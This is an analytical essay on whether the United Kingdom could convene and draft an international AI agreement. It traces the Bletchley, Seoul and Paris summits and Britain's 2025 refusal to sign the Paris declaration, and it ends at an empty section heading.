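# The United Kingdom as convenor and potential drafter of an international AI agreement

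## What does it take to convene and draft an international agreement?

An international agreement is a written text in which governments state what they will or will not do about a problem that none of them can handle alone. Governments have negotiated such texts on nuclear weapons, trade and the climate, and since 2023 they have tried to do the same for artificial intelligence (AI). The United Kingdom has put itself forward as a leader of that effort. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a deal on AI in 2027 from the G20, a group of 19 countries plus the European Union and the African Union. Britain holds the group's presidency that year, and the leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world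 leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). The proposed deal is called the Manchester Compact, after the host city.

The presidency lets Britain call the meetings, but whether it could also write the resulting agreement is a separate question. The convenor is the state that calls a negotiation, invites the parties and sets the first agenda. The drafter is the state or group that writes the text from which the others negotiate. A chair runs the talks and may propose compromise wording. One government can fill all three roles, but several often share them. Canada called the talks that produced the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, Austria wrote the first draft, and a South African diplomat chaired the final conference in Oslo.

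### From mandate to ratification

Talks start with a mandate, which is a decision by the participating states on what they will negotiate, by when, and what sort of text they want. The convenor has more influence over the mandate than over most of what follows, but breaking promises made at this point has serious consequences, as Denmark found at the UN climate summit it hosted in Copenhagen in 2009. It was Brazil's turn to preside, on behalf of Latin America, but a Danish negotiator secured the presidency for Denmark, partly by promising developing countries a legally binding result. *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?* (Walker and Biedenkopf, 2020) reports that Brazil, South Africa, India and China took offence when the Danish prime minister, Lars Rasmussen, later announced that a "politically" binding agreement would be enough, and that they insisted Denmark follow the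 rules to the letter from then on.

The choice of forum determines who takes part and how they make decisions. The UN climate talks had 195 parties and worked by consensus, whereas the UN General Assembly can vote. The G20 is far smaller and has no founding charter or permanent secretariat, so the presidency prepares the drafts. The leaders' personal representatives ("sherpas") then negotiate them. This gives the convenor a more direct role in drafting than in most UN negotiations, but most of the world's governments do not take part.

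The next step is the zero draft, the first full text that the parties receive for negotiation. Whoever writes it picks the headings, defines the terms and decides what to leave out, and everyone else must work to change those choices. For example, the drafter's definition of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, determines which companies a rule on it covers, until a delegation objects. In the UN Security Council, each subject has a penholder, the member that by informal custom writes the first draft.

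Delegations then put square brackets around wording they do not accept and add their own alternatives beside it. A hypothetical line on AI might become "Developers [shall] [should] report [serious] incidents to [national authorities] [an international body]", which allows eight possible sentences. Two months before the Copenhagen climate summit, the draft text had 200 pages and 2,000 bracketed options, and an official meeting that October failed to reduce them. A text is hard to shorten when every delegation can edit it. When two co-chairs released a shortened climate draft in October 2015, developing countries objected, and the number of brackets grew again.

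Negotiators usually break a deadlock by letting the chair write a single text. A delegation that proposes a compromise itself reveals that it would accept less than its stated position, so parties have a reason to leave this to the chair. The safer choice for the chair is a compilation text, which sets out the parties' own proposals as bracketed options. The riskier choice is a chair's text, which contains the chair's own guess at a compromise. If the parties accept a chair's text, the final deal settles around it, so it carries real power. At the Paris climate summit of 2015, the parties had both kinds of text after a week and chose the French compromise draft, which was unusual for those talks. France then picked the more ambitious of two options wherever it could. At the earlier Copenhagen summit, the parties refused a Danish compromise text without seeing it, though one experienced negotiator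 interviewed by Walker and Biedenkopf thought it "a good balance and a realistic scenario".

A draft becomes an agreed text when it is adopted, either by a vote or by consensus, which means that no vote is held and no participant formally objects. *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (Tallberg 2006) explains why this rule matters so much to whoever drafts the text. Under consensus, a text can pass only if every state prefers it to no agreement, so adding a party can rule out texts but never make new ones possible. Under majority rule, a text has to satisfy only enough states to make up the majority, so more texts can pass and the chair has more room to steer towards the one it prefers. Consensus also gives small objectors a great deal of power. Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan and Venezuela were enough to stop the adoption of the Copenhagen deal, which the American president had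 negotiated with the leaders of four large developing countries. In Paris, Nicaragua threatened to block adoption again, but the chair and his allies persuaded it to hold back its objections until after the text had passed.

A declaration is finished at this point, though governments may still add their names. A treaty also needs signature, by which a government normally signals that it intends to join, and then ratification, the formal act by which the state accepts the obligations. Legislatures can intervene between the two steps. The British government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and in the United States a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Drafters can no longer change the text by then, so they write with those legislatures in mind from the start.

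### Declaration or treaty

Under international law, a treaty binds the states that join it. They must carry it out in good faith, and the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars them from using their domestic law to justify breaking it. A political declaration states commitments without making them legally binding, though a government that ignores one may damage its reputation or find other governments less willing to cooperate with it later.

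An international agreement is legally binding if the states meant to create legal obligations, whatever its title. A "compact", for example, could be binding or non-binding. The evidence of intent is in the wording, such as whether the text uses "shall" or "should" and whether it has clauses on ratification and entry into force. On the last day of the 2015 Paris climate talks, the American secretary of state, John Kerry, telephoned the French chair, Laurent Fabius, to say that the United States could not accept the final text. It said that developed countries "shall" take the lead in cutting emissions, where an earlier version had said "should", and the stronger verb would have required the approval of a hostile Senate. The French presidency described "shall" as a typographical error and restored "should" without reopening the session.

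Treaties usually take years to negotiate. The Paris Agreement on climate change took four years from launch to adoption, and the previous attempt had failed. Britain will hold the G20 presidency for only twelve months, and the G20 usually produces a leaders' declaration, so the Manchester summit is much more likely to end in a declaration than a treaty. A declaration would be easier to agree on but less valuable.

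### Leadership, and the power of the chair

In 1991 the political scientist Oran Young distinguished three kinds of leadership in building international regimes, the lasting rules and institutions that states set up for a particular issue. Structural leadership turns material power into bargaining leverage, as when a state with a huge market makes refusal costly. Entrepreneurial leadership is skill in negotiating, which includes framing issues in ways others can accept, finding formulas for agreement, and brokering deals. Intellectual leadership uses ideas to change how negotiators understand the problem and which solutions they think are possible.

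Young held that reaching an agreement depends largely on how these kinds of leadership interact. The Antarctic case supports this. By the late 1940s there were ideas for settling the rival claims there, but no powerful state backed them and there was little skilled brokerage, and the effort failed. A treaty came only in 1959. Britain cannot force an AI agreement on the United States or China, so it would have to lead through ideas and brokerage and get a more powerful state to back the effort.

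Tallberg argues that governments, which guard their authority jealously, let one of their number chair negotiations because talks without a chair tend to break down in predictable ways. Agendas overflow, or coalitions keep shifting so that each proposal loses to the next. States respond by giving the chair agenda management, which covers the order of business, the form of the meetings and the right to speak. Parties also hide what they would accept, since candour invites exploitation, and so can walk away from a deal that all of them would have preferred to nothing. The chair acts as a broker by having each party disclose its limits in private and looking for a text that fits them all. Finally, a group that has to deal with outsiders needs representation, so the chair speaks for it.

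Agenda management is easy to see in the G20. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), a text from Chapel Hill, North Carolina, is dated September 2026, during the American presidency, and is kept in the G20 Research Group's archive. It opens with productivity, competitiveness and industrial growth. Burnham's starting point for the following year is that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) from the Prime Minister's Office.

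Tallberg expects chairs to pursue their own interests. A chair controls the procedure and knows more than the parties about what each would accept. It can use both advantages to find the texts that cannot be changed to benefit one state without making another worse off, and then choose the one closest to its own preferences. Members tolerate some of this from a rotating chair because each expects a turn. The G20 presidency rotates, so on this theory Britain should have some latitude, though the G20's reliance on consensus removes much of it.

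Walker and Biedenkopf object that theories of this type assume any chair can use the tools of the office. A chair's formal powers extend little beyond opening and closing sessions, applying the rules of procedure and announcing decisions, and it needs the parties' consent to mediate or draft. Denmark and France held the same office under the same consensus rule, but the parties accepted France as drafter and not Denmark. Walker and Biedenkopf attribute the difference to trust, which depends on how the parties see the chair's ability, integrity and goodwill. The Danes had consulted a small group in secret, and a version of their text that favoured the United States leaked on the second day of the summit. In an earlier study based on 55 interviews, 97.5 percent of respondents thought the Danish process lacked transparency and inclusiveness. The French also worked in private for the last two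 days of their summit, but delegates still called the process transparent.

Two summits are weak evidence, and much had changed between them. The United States and China had issued a joint declaration on climate, renewable energy had become much cheaper, and countries could now set their own targets. Walker and Biedenkopf acknowledge this and call trust necessary but not sufficient. Their cases are better evidence that distrust can defeat a sensible draft than that trust will get one adopted.

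### Five tests for a would-be drafter

Put together, these accounts suggest what to ask of a state that offers to write the text.

- Does it have the expertise? This means the subject and the procedure both. The official who took over Denmark's preparations knew climate policy well but came from a G20 background and did not understand UN consensus. A Chinese representative told him that his draft was "so bad and unbalanced that we didn't even photocopy it". Britain's main asset is the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier AI. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* cites the institute, under its earlier name, as the basis of British "global leadership on AI safety and governance".
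- Do the main parties trust it? Burnham has pitched Britain as an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. France had to work for that reputation, and took care to keep its distance from the European Union, its own bloc.
- Is it consistent at home? Neither Young nor Tallberg has this as a separate item. It follows from integrity, since negotiators infer a chair's aims from its conduct. Britain plans to seek international agreement first and a dedicated AI law afterwards, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).
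- Does it control a forum? Britain will have the G20, for a year.
- Does it have the diplomatic staff? Fabius averaged one round-the-world trip a month before the Paris summit, and France had an embassy network that few countries could match. Unity counts as well as numbers. Denmark had rival teams in two offices and lost its lead negotiator two months before the summit opened.

Doing well on one test does not make up for failing another. Denmark had the forum and had invested more in its summit than any previous host, but the parties still would not read its draft.

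### The British claim, 2023 to 2026

- November 2023: Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hailed its results, Quartz reported, among them the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
- May 2024: Britain and South Korea co-hosted a second summit, in Seoul.
- February 2025: Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
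- July 2026: Burnham appointed the first Cabinet-level AI minister and set up an AI Taskforce under the prime minister, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026).
- September 2026: Burnham said that Britain would use its G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement, Stanciuc reported, and the Cabinet Office named Manchester as the venue.
- 30 November 2026: Burnham told a parliamentary committee that a new conversation about AI had to start, in an exchange that Byrne (2026) transcribed in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The Manchester Compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).
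- 2 December 2026: Business Quarter reported that a domestic AI law would wait for the international agreement.

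## What did Britain achieve at Bletchley Park in 2023?

Britain's claim to lead on AI rests mostly on the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration about the risks of frontier AI. But the declaration created no legal duties, and only ten countries and the EU supported a more specific statement on testing AI models, released on the summit's second day.

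### The guest list

On a visit to Washington in June 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, sought President Biden's backing for an AI summit, according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). Britain announced the event that month. Some critics objected that it added one more process to a crowded field, according to Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023). Two representatives of the prime minister, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, began formal talks with other governments and the AI companies only in early September, about two months before the summit.

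The hardest decision was whether to include China. The government first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries", the Financial Times reported, and the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, was still working out China's exact role when he attended the UN General Assembly that autumn. Liz Truss, a former prime minister from Sunak's party, wrote to ask him to reconsider the invitation, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). She argued that no reasonable person would expect China to keep its agreements. Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, quotes Sunak's answer that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

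British officials also went to China before the summit. Clifford told the newsletter ChinaTalk, in *Matt Clifford*, that they tried to invite people from the Chinese government, companies and universities. He was struck that his hosts wanted to discuss much the same risks that Western AI safety researchers discuss online. At the Beijing Academy of AI, the presentation on risk covered autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself without human help. The Chinese delegation to the summit included Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, and people from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent.

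CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* describes how Britain looked for countries from each region and income group to fill the remaining places. Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda took part. This made the summit's membership broader than that of the G7, whose members were already working on a code of conduct for AI developers.

### Why only frontier AI

Britain limited the summit to frontier AI, and mainly to the risks of misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and of losing control over advanced systems. In its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the government acknowledged that bias, misinformation and mass automation also mattered, but preferred to leave them to national governments and existing international processes, including those at the OECD and the Council of Europe.

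The official reason for focusing on future models was to avoid duplication, but the focus also made agreement easier. In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Atlantic Council, 2023), Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray suspected that governments agree more readily on distant, ill-defined risks than on copyright or election disinformation. They seem to have been right. The EU, the United States and China already had different rules or plans for existing AI products, and a joint text about those products would have exposed the differences, while a warning about future models did not require any of them to change a law.

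China had also just set out its own position in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced on 18 October. The initiative called for AI to remain under human control at all times and for a testing system that distinguishes levels of risk. It also supported talks within the UN on an international body to govern AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. So by the time Wu arrived in England, his government had publicly endorsed much of what the declaration would contain.

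The countries agreed to the declaration on the first day of the summit, so officials must have settled nearly all of the wording in the weeks before. Little is public about who proposed which phrases. *On the UK Summit*, a commentary on the web forum LessWrong, complained that the negotiators had softened the language on the most important issues.

### The declaration, clause by clause

In the strongest passage of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the countries accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", by intent or by accident. They named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of concern, and recognised that control problems might arise because nobody fully understands what the models can do. It was new and useful that the Chinese and American governments endorsed this together,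 because a state that has accepted a risk in writing finds it harder to dismiss the subject later.

The commitments are much weaker. The signatories "affirm", "recognise", "welcome" and "resolve", and the word "shall" does not appear. They resolved to cooperate more, to support a network of scientific research on frontier safety, and to keep talking. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "risk-based policies across our countries", which could differ with national circumstances and laws. They encouraged AI developers to be transparent about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The only item with a date was the next meeting, in 2024.

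Several phrases in the Bletchley Declaration look like concessions made to win signatures, though this is an inference from the text, as the drafts are not public. "Where appropriate" or "as appropriate" occurs five times. The reference to a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach suited Britain and the United States, and the reference to human rights, transparency and data protection suited the EU. Developing countries got passages on the digital divide and on help with building their own AI capacity. The text also refers five times to existing forums, which reassured governments that wanted the UN to keep its role. China was one of these governments, and *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), a report by its official news agency, Xinhua, stressed the country's call for developing countries to have more say.

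The declaration lacks much of what a binding agreement would need. It sets no threshold above which a model counts as dangerous. Its definition of frontier AI covers whatever matches or exceeds "today's most advanced models", so it changes as the technology advances. The declaration creates no duty to report incidents and provides for no inspections or penalties. It also does not mention human extinction, which Sunak had raised as a possibility before the summit.

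### Where was China on the second day?

Wu spoke at the opening plenary on 1 November, on the same stage as the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and China joined the declaration that day. Accounts differ on whether China took part on 2 November. Kinnard (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, that China did not attend. The Chinese science ministry told Reuters that Wu had been at a ministerial meeting (*China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not*, 2023). Hall and Ray put Wu in closed meetings of government leaders. Horsfall wrote, in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, that Chinese officials came on both days but were not invited to one public meeting on AI safety and security.

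The UK government's programme for the *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists two parallel meetings that day, which probably explains the confusion. Sunak convened a small group of governments, companies and experts, while the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met her foreign counterparts. Wu was most likely in Donelan's meeting. That fits the Chinese ministry's description and Dowden's remark the day before that some sessions were for like-minded countries and might not be appropriate for China.

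Further evidence comes from Cuéllar, who attended the closing session with Sunak, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) does not list Wu among the session's participants. They discussed, among other things, how best to engage China, which would have been an odd topic with a Chinese minister present. The British government refused to comment on which countries attended which sessions, and Wu did not appear in the group photograph.

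Britain included China in the process but not in the leaders' session, so Sunak could tell critics at home that the sensitive discussions were among allies. The arrangement worked for two days, but it would be hard to repeat in a negotiation where China expected equal standing.

### The testing statement

*Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), the separate second-day text, has a different legal character because it is a chair's statement, in which Britain recorded what the participants in a session had concluded. It lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China, India, Brazil and Kenya are not on the list. Cuéllar wrote soon afterwards that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had joined the commitment on testing before release.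 The official list contradicts this claim, which probably came from a mix-up with the declaration.

The participants agreed that developers and governments should assess new models for dangerous capabilities before and after release. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure outside testing happens, and planned to build the capacity for it "depending on their circumstances". They also planned to share results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so securely. Britain contributed its new AI Safety Institute.

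The statement on testing went further than the declaration because it described work that somebody would have to carry out, but it gave no government the power to demand a model or stop its release. Britain described the result more firmly in *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023), which records that countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. A company's lawyer could easily have argued that the statement promised less, since much of it was plans and acknowledgements.

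It is unclear whether China rejected the testing plan or never had a real chance to join. Reuters reported that China did not agree to the plan and that the Chinese ministry declined to explain why. Britain apparently kept Wu out of the session that produced the plan, so the lack of Chinese agreement is poor evidence of what China would have accepted from a more inclusive process.

All the countries present welcomed a plan for a scientific report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report became the International AI Safety Report.

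### Complaints about the agenda and the room

Criticism of the narrow agenda began weeks before the event, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported. Harris also called for action on "the full spectrum" of AI risks in a speech at the American embassy, and some delegates at the summit pressed for more attention to bias, disinformation and lost jobs. Britain replied that other forums already covered those harms. Its chair's summary partly addressed the criticism by recording a view that governments should tackle present harms with the same energy as future ones.

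The influence of companies was a related worry. Hall and Ray thought American technology firms had helped shift the debate towards catastrophic risk, but also that no rules would work without the firms' support. Sunak added to this worry by ending the summit with an onstage interview of Elon Musk, which Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, found "oddly deferential". In the organisers' favour, seven leading developers had published their safety policies just before the summit, which gave outsiders something to check the companies against.

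Governments were better represented at the summit than other groups. Hall and Ray found the presence of the Global South outside government delegations "middling at best", and many of the research institutions there were European or American. Non-government guests learned of their places a month or less before the summit. British visas took three weeks on average, so a researcher in Nairobi or Jakarta would have had to apply quickly. Taylor Wessing's *The AI Safety Summit* also recorded complaints that civil society and campaign groups had too few places.

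The organisers had defended the event's small size as necessary for a focused discussion. They planned for about 100 participants and had about 150, and they held four earlier events with bodies such as the Royal Society and the British Academy to collect other views. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, warned that a conversation confined to the Euro-Atlantic countries and China would miss a great deal, and Britain and its partners announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa. These were reasonable responses for a first meeting, but the funding and earlier events did not give the absent groups any influence over the text.

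Few heads of government came. The US and French presidents and the German chancellor stayed away, and Italy's Giorgia Meloni was the only G7 leader there besides Rishi Sunak, the host. The United States also took some of the attention by announcing its own AI safety institute at the summit, though a British official told Bloomberg that the UK government had known of the plan for months.

### Seoul, May 2024

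The Seoul summit followed on 21 and 22 May 2024. Henry de Zoete, who had led on Bletchley as Sunak's AI adviser, was Britain's co-lead negotiator, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. The summit produced three main texts, each with its own set of supporters.

| Text | Who backed it | China |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, from the leaders' session | Ten countries and the EU | Did not sign |
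| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU, including India and Kenya | Did not sign |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at the launch | One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed |

The same ten countries and the EU backed both the testing statement at Bletchley and the Seoul Declaration. In the declaration, their leaders called for AI to be safe, innovative and inclusive, and agreed to link up their AI safety institutes. The ministers took on the harder question of how to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and planned to develop proposals before the next summit, in France.

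The companies made the most concrete promises, though these were voluntary. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk that it chose itself, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them.

China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement. It may have found a text about thresholds harder to accept than one about shared concern, or it may not have wanted to strengthen a process run by American allies when it preferred the UN. The two summits do not show which reason mattered more, but either would be a problem for a British draft with real obligations.

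### Why convening was the easier part

Britain did well as convenor. It went from an announcement to an agreed text in about five months, won the support of both the United States and China, and found hosts for two more summits. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Chinese leaders repeatedly praised Bletchley's role in international AI governance. Gill judged the package to be close to the best outcome that had seemed plausible two weeks earlier. Gill also thought Britain had little chance of leading a regime that included both the United States and China, because most of the leading companies were American and China had more economic power than Britain.

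Bletchley gives less support to the case for Britain as a drafter of binding rules, because the negotiators put off the questions such rules depend on. At the closing session, leaders and executives discussed how to define a dangerous level of capability and how to verify that countries were keeping their word. Several participants wanted to turn voluntary commitments into law. Some suggested that developers should have to prove certain models safe before releasing them, or that governments should test models during training. Britain put these ideas in the chair's summary, mostly without naming who held them, and left them for later summits. As chair, Britain could write that summary without the consent it would need from the other parties for a treaty clause.

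Britain also chose the guests in 2023, which it cannot do in the same way at the G20. Argentina, Mexico, Russia, South Africa and the African Union belong to the G20 but were not parties to the Bletchley Declaration. Because the G20 works by consensus, Russia alone could block a text that every country at Bletchley would have signed.

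## Why did Britain refuse to sign the Paris declaration in 2025?

In February 2025, at the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley, 58 countries signed a leaders' statement on AI, but Britain did not. The government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address hard questions about national security. The security complaint was fair, but the one about governance is harder to accept because the Bletchley Declaration had been no clearer. The United States also refused to sign, which probably influenced the British decision, although Downing Street denied it.

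### The statement and its signatories

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to promote investment and optimism about AI, and the summit's name no longer included the word "safety". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was there, recalls in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participants presented company safety frameworks and new security threats in hotels around the city, because the official programme had no place for them.

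The leaders' text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, is about 800 words long. Its signatories set six priorities:

- wider access to AI
- AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on jobs
- environmental sustainability
- international cooperation on governance

The declaration's modest practical steps included a platform to support public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on its effects on work. In the one paragraph on safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised more work on information integrity and transparency.

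The copy of the Paris declaration published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. The list includes 22 of the 28 countries that had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, among them China and India. The other six are Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, though some of the last four may not have taken part. More important for Britain's present plans, 13 of the G20's 19 member countries signed.

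### What the government said

Keir Starmer, the prime minister, whose Labour government had replaced Rishi Sunak's in July 2024, did not attend the summit and sent the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, instead. On the summit's last day a spokesman said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it" and lacked enough practical clarity on global governance.

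The explanation hardly changed afterwards. In July, during a House of Lords session on AI and the news media, the Earl of Effingham asked why Britain had refused to sign (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Baroness Twycross, a culture minister, could not answer on the spot and promised to write. Her letter of 24 July repeats the February wording almost exactly (Twycross, 2025). She gives no example of an unclear passage and does not say which security questions the statement should have covered.

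LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street also said the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security". The news report *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* quotes someone close to the British government who called the wording "too restrictive". A text can be vague in one place and restrictive in another, but the public explanation mentioned only what was missing. If ministers also thought the statement would hold back the AI industry, they left out a reason that might have mattered more.

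### Was the Bletchley Declaration any clearer?

Britain had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so that text is a fair standard for both complaints.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where governments should cooperate | Existing forums, without naming any, and future AI safety summits | A planned UN dialogue and scientific panel; also refers to the OECD, G7, G20 and others |
| What they should do about risk | Develop their own risk-based policies, including tests and evaluation metrics | Continue work on information integrity and transparency |
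| Security risks named | Cyber and biological risks, disinformation, misuse, loss of control | Risks to information integrity |
| "National security" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Paris text is slightly more specific about governance institutions than the Bletchley Declaration. The Paris signatories reaffirmed a commitment to start the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, two bodies planned under a 2024 UN agreement. Neither text assigns tasks to particular governments or sets up a way to check that they are done. A state that accepted the Bletchley wording had little reason to reject the Paris wording as unclear.

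The complaint about security is much stronger. The Bletchley Declaration lists several ways AI could threaten national security, although it does not use that phrase. The Paris statement omits nearly all of them. It also drops the work on risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul, an omission Transformer's *Leaked* noted when it published a draft before the summit. The French organisers seem to have left these subjects out deliberately, since Transformer reports that the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

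A footnote in the copy of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* that the Council of the European Union (2025) circulated on 7 February limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Britain therefore could not reasonably have expected a passage on weapons. But using a civilian model to help attack a power grid is also a matter of national security, and the Bletchley text had covered that sort of misuse.

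The government could have made a better argument by saying that the Paris summit had abandoned an agreed programme, and quoting the Seoul text to prove it. A first summit can reasonably end in general language, but by the third, governments should have been agreeing on thresholds and tests.

### Was it about the United States?

LBC quoted a Downing Street spokesman as saying, "This isn't about the US." Asked whether Britain had followed the American lead, the prime minister's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*.

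The government very likely knew something of the American position. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported on the Monday, the summit's first day, that the United States did not want the statement to mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The same day, Kyle told Politico that Britain was still negotiating and called the United States an "unignorable force", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. On the Tuesday, the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked "excessive regulation" from the summit stage. Confirmation that Britain would not sign came soon afterwards.

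Before the summit opened, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that signing the draft would not be in the American administration's interests, and that if the United States declined, Britain "should strongly consider also declining". Bradley's comment shows that alignment with the United States was a familiar argument among British AI policy specialists, but it is not evidence of what ministers thought, since Bradley no longer worked for the government.

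There is also evidence against the view that Britain refused in order to follow the United States. UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025) notes that Politico was already reporting on the Monday, before Vance spoke, that Britain would not sign, so his speech cannot have caused the refusal. *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* reports that Kyle said the same day that Britain would go ahead with mandatory testing of AI models, including American ones, and would not soften its online safety rules to please Washington.

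The other texts Britain backed in Paris point the same way. There were at least two:

- The Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, which France launched with two UN agencies. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists Britain among ten supporting governments, and the United States is not one of them.
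- A statement on cybersecurity, which Downing Street and Twycross both mentioned.

Britain supported the coalition even though sustainability was one of the themes the Americans disliked, so it was probably not simply copying the American position. Its support also makes it unlikely that Britain rejected the leaders' statement because of the environmental language.

In *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, Critch and Luke argue that Starmer's government had favoured light regulation from the start because it badly wanted economic growth, and that the refusal followed from this policy more than from American pressure. This fits the "too restrictive" remark well but undermines the official explanation, because a government worried about heavy regulation would not normally object that a non-binding text was too weak.

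In *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green attribute the refusal to both strategic alignment with the United States and an existing preference for less precautionary rules than the EU's. This account is the most convincing because the statement offered Britain little that it wanted, and signing after the Americans had objected would also have hurt it diplomatically. No published document shows how much weight ministers gave to each consideration.

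### Critics and defenders

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, criticised both the statement and the refusal. On the Monday it called the text "not strong enough" and said it had no means of holding companies accountable for harm. After the refusal, its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The two criticisms are consistent, because the institute wanted stronger commitments and the government had not said which ones it wanted.

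Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, said that the government risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" as a leader on safe AI (*UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility*, 2025). Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reported that Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data, a non-profit, wondered whether ministers objected to anything in the text or were trying to stay on good terms with President Trump and American investors. The trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed the decision, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

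Some of those most concerned about AI risk also thought the statement was not worth signing. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger safety rules, had urged countries not to sign it, according to CSIS. Olson, in *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, found the British reason "more sensible" than the American one, since the text did almost nothing to make AI safer. On this view, Britain helped the summit series by refusing to treat vague language as progress.

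That defence would be more persuasive if Britain had offered better wording. Transformer published a draft dated 30 January that is almost identical to the final statement. Britain therefore had time to propose changes, and anything it asked for in the last days had no visible effect. The government has not published any amendments. When a peer asked in February whether it would suggest some, the government repeated its complaint about practical clarity, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

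In April another peer, Baroness Kramer, asked which words Britain had wanted removed. The minister, Lord Vallance, offered to write to her with "the precise details", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). Twycross's letter three months later did not include them. This was a missed opportunity for a country that wants to draft an international agreement. A page of alternative text on security would have shown other governments what Britain wanted and how well it could draft.

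### What did the refusal cost?

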